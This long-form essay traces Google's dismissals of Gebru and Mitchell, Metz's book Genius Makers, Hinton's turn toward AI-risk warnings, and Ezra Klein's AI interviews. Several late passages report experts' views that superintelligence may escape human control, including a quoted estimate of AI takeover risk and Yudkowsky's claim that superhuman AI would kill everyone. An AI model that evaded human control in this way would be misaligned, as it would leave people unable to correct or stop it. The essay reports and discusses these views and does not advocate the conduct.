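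On February 19 Google dismissed Mitchell. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, the company accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell wrote on Twitter that firing Gebru had begun a "domino effect of trauma" and that Google was punishing the team for it. She belonged to a new union at Google's parent company, and in January the union had said it was concerned about retaliation.

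These accounts are compatible. Anyone who copied emails to document how Google treated a colleague would probably copy other people's private messages too, and most companies would object to an employee sending them outside the company. Google's statement didn't identify the documents, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was, or whether Google would have fired a manager for it if she had kept quiet about Gebru.

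### What Google promised

Hours before Mitchell's announcement, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure. It did not disclose the findings, but promised to tie the pay of vice presidents and above partly to diversity goals, simplify the approval of research papers, have personnel staff review sensitive departures, and hire more people to work on retaining employees. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," Dean wrote in the memo, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). He apologised, but not to Gebru directly. Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's team, had complained the day before that there had been "zero accountability".

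In April, Samy Bengio resigned. Both women had reported to him and considered him an ally. In May, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200. In Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021), an employee said that the company could not keep its credibility in research without big changes.

Google carried out some of its promises. According to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), it revised its review of research papers and more than doubled its retention staff after "a prominent researcher left". That year a committee of senior executives also considered large language models, and let research continue "cautiously" but required a full ethics review before any launch. Google therefore thought the paper's subject deserved its senior executives' attention, which makes its refusal to let its own experts publish on it look worse.

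### The Times's reporting

Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi reported Gebru's departure for the Times on December 3, 2020. The headline, as listed by Google News, was "Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I." The wording left open whether Google had fired her, which The Verge stated as fact. The Times's headline also gave the paper as the cause. The Wall Street Journal's headline also mentioned an "impolitic email," which was closer to Google's stated reasons. Metz later reported Mitchell's dismissal.

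Other outlets reported most of the news first. Platformer was the first to publish the emails from Gebru and Dean. Axios published Pichai's December memo to staff and was the first to report the policy changes, and Bloomberg broke the news of Croak's appointment. Reuters relied on Google's statement and Mitchell's Twitter announcement to report her dismissal, since she did not answer its request for comment.

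In May 2022 the Times published its own story about Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, which Engadget summarised in *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings*. Chatterjee and some colleagues had written a paper disputing Google's claim that its software could design parts of computer chips better than people. Google refused to publish the paper and dismissed him in March, soon after the group tried to take the matter to Pichai and the board. The company said it had "terminated" him "with cause" and that the paper did not meet its standards.

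This sounds a lot like Gebru's case, but Wakabayashi wrote on Twitter that one of the original paper's authors accused Chatterjee of harassing her, while Chatterjee's lawyer said he had only been defending "scientific integrity". A company may have good reasons to reject a paper or dismiss someone, but in both cases Google was judging criticism of its own technology, and readers could not easily check its conclusions.

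### Gebru and Mitchell since

In late 2021 Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to use. The move suited her earlier work on "model cards", which she, Gebru and others had proposed in 2019. These short documents explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute on December 2, 2021, exactly a year after she announced her firing. One of its first projects used satellite images of South African townships to study the legacy of apartheid. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including rationalism and effective altruism. She compares their followers to twentieth-century eugenicists. She also considers the attempt to build AGI inherently unsafe, and many people in AI safety would agree.

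On September 30, 2026, she and three other recipients won the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize sometimes called the alternative Nobel. The jury honoured her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026).

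## "Genius Makers" and Ezra Klein's first year of AI interviews

Dutton published *Genius Makers*, Metz's history of deep learning, on March 16, 2021, a month after the Slate Star Codex article. The book tells how a few researchers kept working on neural networks when most of their field had given up on the idea, and how Google, Facebook and other companies then competed to hire them. Metz drew on 400 interviews from eight years of reporting and did another 100 for the book, according to the writer Calum Chace, who reviewed it. *Genius Makers* also covers Gebru's clash with Amazon, but not her dispute with Google, which happened after Metz had finished the book.

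A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units in layers, very loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. To train a network to recognise cats, researchers feed in a photograph, compare the output with the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a great many photographs, the network can usually recognise cats in new ones, although nobody has given it any rules about ears or whiskers. The lack of such rules also makes its mistakes hard to trace.

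Frank Rosenblatt experimented with an early neural network in the 1950s and told reporters that such machines would one day walk, talk, copy themselves and go into space. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, helped turn most researchers against the idea, and Geoffrey Hinton spent three decades trying to make it work. In *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, an episode of the machine-learning podcast Gradient Dissent, Metz compared Rosenblatt's promises with today's claims about AGI. Rosenblatt was very wrong about the timing, but neural networks did work once researchers had enough data and fast enough chips.

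Most of Hinton's rivals tried to write rules for the computer to follow. The linguist Chris Brockett had spent nearly seven years doing this for language when he realised, in the early 2000s, that newer methods would make his work useless. Muellerfreitag's review of the book, also titled *Genius Makers*, recounts that he had a panic attack so severe that colleagues took him to hospital. The reviewer in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* had belonged to the rule-writing camp for most of a forty-year career, and had known nothing about how the other side won.

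### The auction, the laboratories and the disputes

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won ImageNet, a contest in recognising images. They then put their tiny company up for auction. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind all took part, and Google won with $44 million. Lukas Biewald, the host of Gradient Dissent and a machine-learning entrepreneur, told Metz that this was the only story in the book he didn't totally believe. Metz answered that several people directly involved had confirmed it, and that the price had been one of the hardest facts to establish. (The Los Angeles Times' *AI’s humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021) gives $43 million.)

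Microsoft should have had an advantage, because Hinton had worked on speech recognition in its laboratory. The results astonished people there, but the company was slow to follow up. Google had Android phones to put the technology in, and its co-founder Larry Page told a senior executive to bet big. Google later paid $650 million for DeepMind, which had 50 employees and no revenue.

Metz told Biewald that the book is about idealistic people who run into corporate and government forces much bigger than they are. OpenAI is a good example, since it kept changing its mind about whether to be a non-profit and whether to share its technology. It also knew how to get attention. Metz considered its robotic hand solving a Rubik's Cube both impressive science and a stunt, with technical caveats that not everyone at OpenAI knew about.

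The book also covers the armed forces' interest in AI. In *Genius Makers*, a review for Times Higher Education, Gilbey (2021) wrote that some companies with firm ethical principles had lost public trust as they moved closer to the defence industry. In 2018, for instance, after thousands of employees protested, Google said it would not renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Gilbey doubted that individuals who refuse such work can do more than delay it. That seems right, since another company can usually take the contract.

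Metz describes a Google system that labelled Black people as gorillas, and a pornography filter that wrongly flagged pictures of Black people far more often than pictures of white people. He blames this partly on the white men who dominate American AI and choose the training pictures. A Financial Times reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks, thought he should have spelled out the consequences of what the industry calls its "sea of dudes" problem. The reviewer also wanted harder questions about the models' limits and energy use, both subjects of Gebru's paper.

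### Does the book take AGI seriously?

Reviewers disagreed about what Metz thinks of AGI. Kirkus Reviews said he makes a convincing case that genuine AI is on the horizon. The Los Angeles Times wrote that he "clearly sides" with people who think AGI may never come, or not for a long time, and who would rather deal with the harms AI already causes. This sort of disagreement delighted Metz, who told Biewald that he aimed to show what people in the field believe and let readers decide.

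The Financial Times reviewer complained that the ambition to build AGI goes "largely unchallenged" in the book, although it frightens many observers. Chace wished Metz had given his own assessment of how far AI had come. According to Chace's review, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AGI might arrive by the end of the century, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought it might take only a couple of decades. Chace wrote that if either was right, people should be paying much more attention.

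Metz was blunter in the interview than in the book. He called the dispute over AGI "a religious argument", four years before he wrote about the rationalists in similar terms. He thought people in Silicon Valley have to believe in a project to attract money and staff, and were applying the same habit to AGI. But he said that engineers know how to build a social network, whereas nobody could describe the path from a machine that plays Go to one that does everything a brain can do. This was a reasonable objection in 2021, but it shows only that the believers lacked a detailed plan, not that they were far from success. Metz also found it "really hard to see" what practical use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would have. The next year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which grew out of GPT-3.

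Other complaints were milder. The Washington Post's reviewer noticed that Metz leaves out people and contributions, but expected this to bother only those who already knew the story. Metz sympathized with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher who often complains that others get the credit for his work, and thought Hinton and his allies had become better known partly because giant companies promoted them. James Fallows, reviewing the book for the Times, observed that it is more about the people than the technology or its effects. Biewald, who knew several of those people, found the details remarkably accurate.

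### Hinton since the book

Hinton opens and closes the book. A bad back has kept him from sitting down for years, which he calls "a long-standing problem". In the last chapter he plays down AGI by asking, roughly, who would want a vacuum cleaner with general intelligence. Biewald said he would quite like one. Metz pointed out that even then Hinton was changing his mind about some things and had come to see the value of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error, guided by rewards.

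He changed his mind about the danger too. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recounts how he left Google in 2023 and began campaigning to warn governments and the public about AI. By October 2026 he wanted companies to prove that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must, and thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, adds that he doesn't expect AI to stop and doesn't think people should refuse to use it. He had given a GPT model his 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and within minutes it had designed an experiment, run it and reported the results, which would once have taken a week.

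The next month he hosted the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He told the audience that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, and compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the main speaker, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

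Hinton was right about neural networks when most experts were wrong, but that doesn't make him a reliable forecaster. His argument about control is stronger than his predicted dates, because it holds no matter when such machines arrive. His change of mind also makes the book's ending look dated. Metz portrayed him as unwilling to go as far as the believers in AGI, but within a few years Hinton was warning about it more urgently than most of them.

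### Klein's interviews in 2021

Ezra Klein, whom Yglesias had named as another reader of Slate Star Codex, co-founded the news site Vox in 2014. He announced in November 2020 that he was leaving for the Times, a week after his co-founder Yglesias said he was leaving Vox. Klein started in January as a columnist and podcast host, according to TheWrap's *Vox Co-Founder Ezra Klein Exits to Become NY Times Columnist, Podcast Host*. He had written mostly about politics and policy, and he often asked who would own AI and who would pay.

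Klein's guest in March was Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer who had long been at the top of his list of people to interview. Chiang argued that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", in a passage that the blog post *Ted Chiang* reproduces. He asked listeners to imagine a world run like Denmark, with free health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new machine, because people mostly fear that companies will use it to cut costs by laying them off.

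This explains the fear of losing a job very well. It doesn't explain the fear of a capable machine with the wrong goal, which would be as dangerous in Copenhagen as in California, although competition for profits could make its builders less careful. Chiang himself worried that people might make advanced AI that can suffer, and then mistreat it. Klein seems to have been impressed. In The New York Times' *Best Of* (2021), the notes for a repeat of the episode, he wrote that Chiang's ideas were "still ringing in my head months later".

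On June 4 Klein began a planned series on AI with Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. He mentioned that colleagues at the Times had written good books on AI, presumably including Metz's, but called Christian's the best general-audience book on the technical questions. Pam (2021) quotes this introduction in *Transcript*. Klein told listeners that machine learning was already deciding which advertisements they saw and how high judges set their bail, and that even many of the people running these systems didn't fully understand them.

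Christian finds the alignment problem in programs already in use. Economists had earlier used the word "alignment" when discussing incentives that fail to serve their purpose, as when a company pays its staff by a measure they can meet without doing the job well. A program trained on past bail decisions can go wrong in a similar way, because it learns to repeat even the unfair ones. The book therefore connects AI ethics with AI safety, though officials can at least switch off a bad bail program once they notice the fault.

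Klein himself feared that AI would learn "the worst of us" and reorder society around it "for the profits of a few". He thought people often left business models out of the conversation. He and Christian also discussed how to regulate algorithms that nobody really understands, and whether automation does more harm by taking away people's dignity than by taking their jobs.

### Altman's successors and Karnofsky's century

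A week later, on June 11, Klein put his questions about profit to Sam Altman. Altman had just written an essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", named after the long trend of computers getting better and cheaper. He expected AI to make housing, health care and education better and cheaper too, by driving the price of much human labour towards zero. That would create enormous wealth but put many people out of work, so he proposed taxing land and companies at 2.5% of their value a year and sharing the money among all adults.

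Klein took the promise of abundance seriously but doubted the politics. In his introduction, quoted in Bownds (2021), *The A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future of Political Power*, he asked whether the people gaining this wealth and power would accept higher taxation or "fight it tooth-and-nail". The New York Times' episode notes, *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution*, describe a choice between a "post-scarcity utopia" and a "feudal dystopia". Klein had a good point, because workers can bargain when employers need them, and in Altman's future employers would need them much less. It would be safer to pass the tax before that happened than to trust the winners to accept it afterwards.

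Klein also asked whether intelligent systems would be colonising the universe in 30 years. Altman believed it would happen someday and didn't think the difference between 10 years and 100 mattered much. He said people were going to "help engineer, or merge with or something, our own descendants", which seemed to him far more important than the tax rate. He passed quickly over the choice between engineering and merging. But the alignment problem would matter a great deal for any successors people engineered, and Altman ran one of the few companies trying to build them.

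Klein ends his episodes by asking guests for reading recommendations, and Altman's included Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch". Its argument also fits AI companies, which may each hurry because they expect the others to.

Yglesias had complained that Metz's February article missed effective altruism. Klein covered the movement in an October 5 episode with Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Karnofsky had started by asking which charities do the most good per dollar. By 2021 he was writing a series of blog posts, "The Most Important Century", in which he argued that AI able to do scientific research could transform the world within decades. If so, helping that change go well could matter to far more people than almost any other good work, because so many people may live afterwards. The argument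 depends heavily on the forecast, and on whether anyone can know in advance which actions will help.

The interview covered AI among many other topics related to doing good. An AI-written abstract of Klein's *Transcript* (2021) mentions misaligned AI and "digital people", meaning minds that run on computers, but doesn't describe how Klein answered.

### Klein's view since 2021

After ChatGPT came out, the show repeated the Christian interview as one of its favourite conversations about AI, under the title *Best Of: Is A.I. the Problem? Or Are We?* (The New York Times). In 2023 Klein wrote more about the speed of change. He thought people might be living in a "potentially brief interregnum" before it became much faster than is safe for society, a phrase quoted in SVWC's *Ezra Klein with Willy Walker on AI*.

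He explained what he would do about it in an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. He didn't think politicians could win a fight to slow AI down on the grounds that it might kill everyone. He argued that they could win a fight to make companies meet a quality standard before releasing a product. For example, if Congress demanded that companies explain how their models reach decisions, progress would slow, because nobody yet knew how to do that.

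He also wanted companies to bear more of the liability for harm they could reasonably have predicted. A microwave maker isn't liable if someone hits another person with the microwave, he said, but is liable if it explodes when a four-year-old pushes all the buttons. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested having independent auditors test models before release. Klein liked the idea in theory but had talked to some of the auditors and doubted they understood the models well enough. He feared that a weak audit would only make a dangerous product look safe.

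Klein wasn't yet convinced that the next generation of language models would be a big advance. That doubt mattered to his approach because he also said, as a "flat finding" from years of covering policy, that policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress. He expected Congress to act only after something had gone badly wrong. The models did keep improving quickly, which makes his proposals more urgent but, by his own reasoning, less likely to take effect in time.

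By March 2025 Klein had become more confident that very capable AI was close. He interviewed Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, in an episode called "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", and urged listeners who doubted it to reconsider. That October, Yudkowsky argued on the show that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. But Klein has not given up the economic argument he discussed with Chiang. He has since said that the alignment problem is "first and foremost" about markets, geopolitics and corporations, and only then about algorithms that nobody can see into. He also finds it "extremely possible" that within a few decades large parts of society will run on systems that people neither understand nor control.

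On October 9, 2026, Klein's guest was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the essay "A.I. as Normal Technology". Narayanan argues that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people can apply what they learned from them. The episode notes, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (The New York Times, 2026), contrast this with the view that AI is "a kind of 'alien mind'", so different that history offers no guide.
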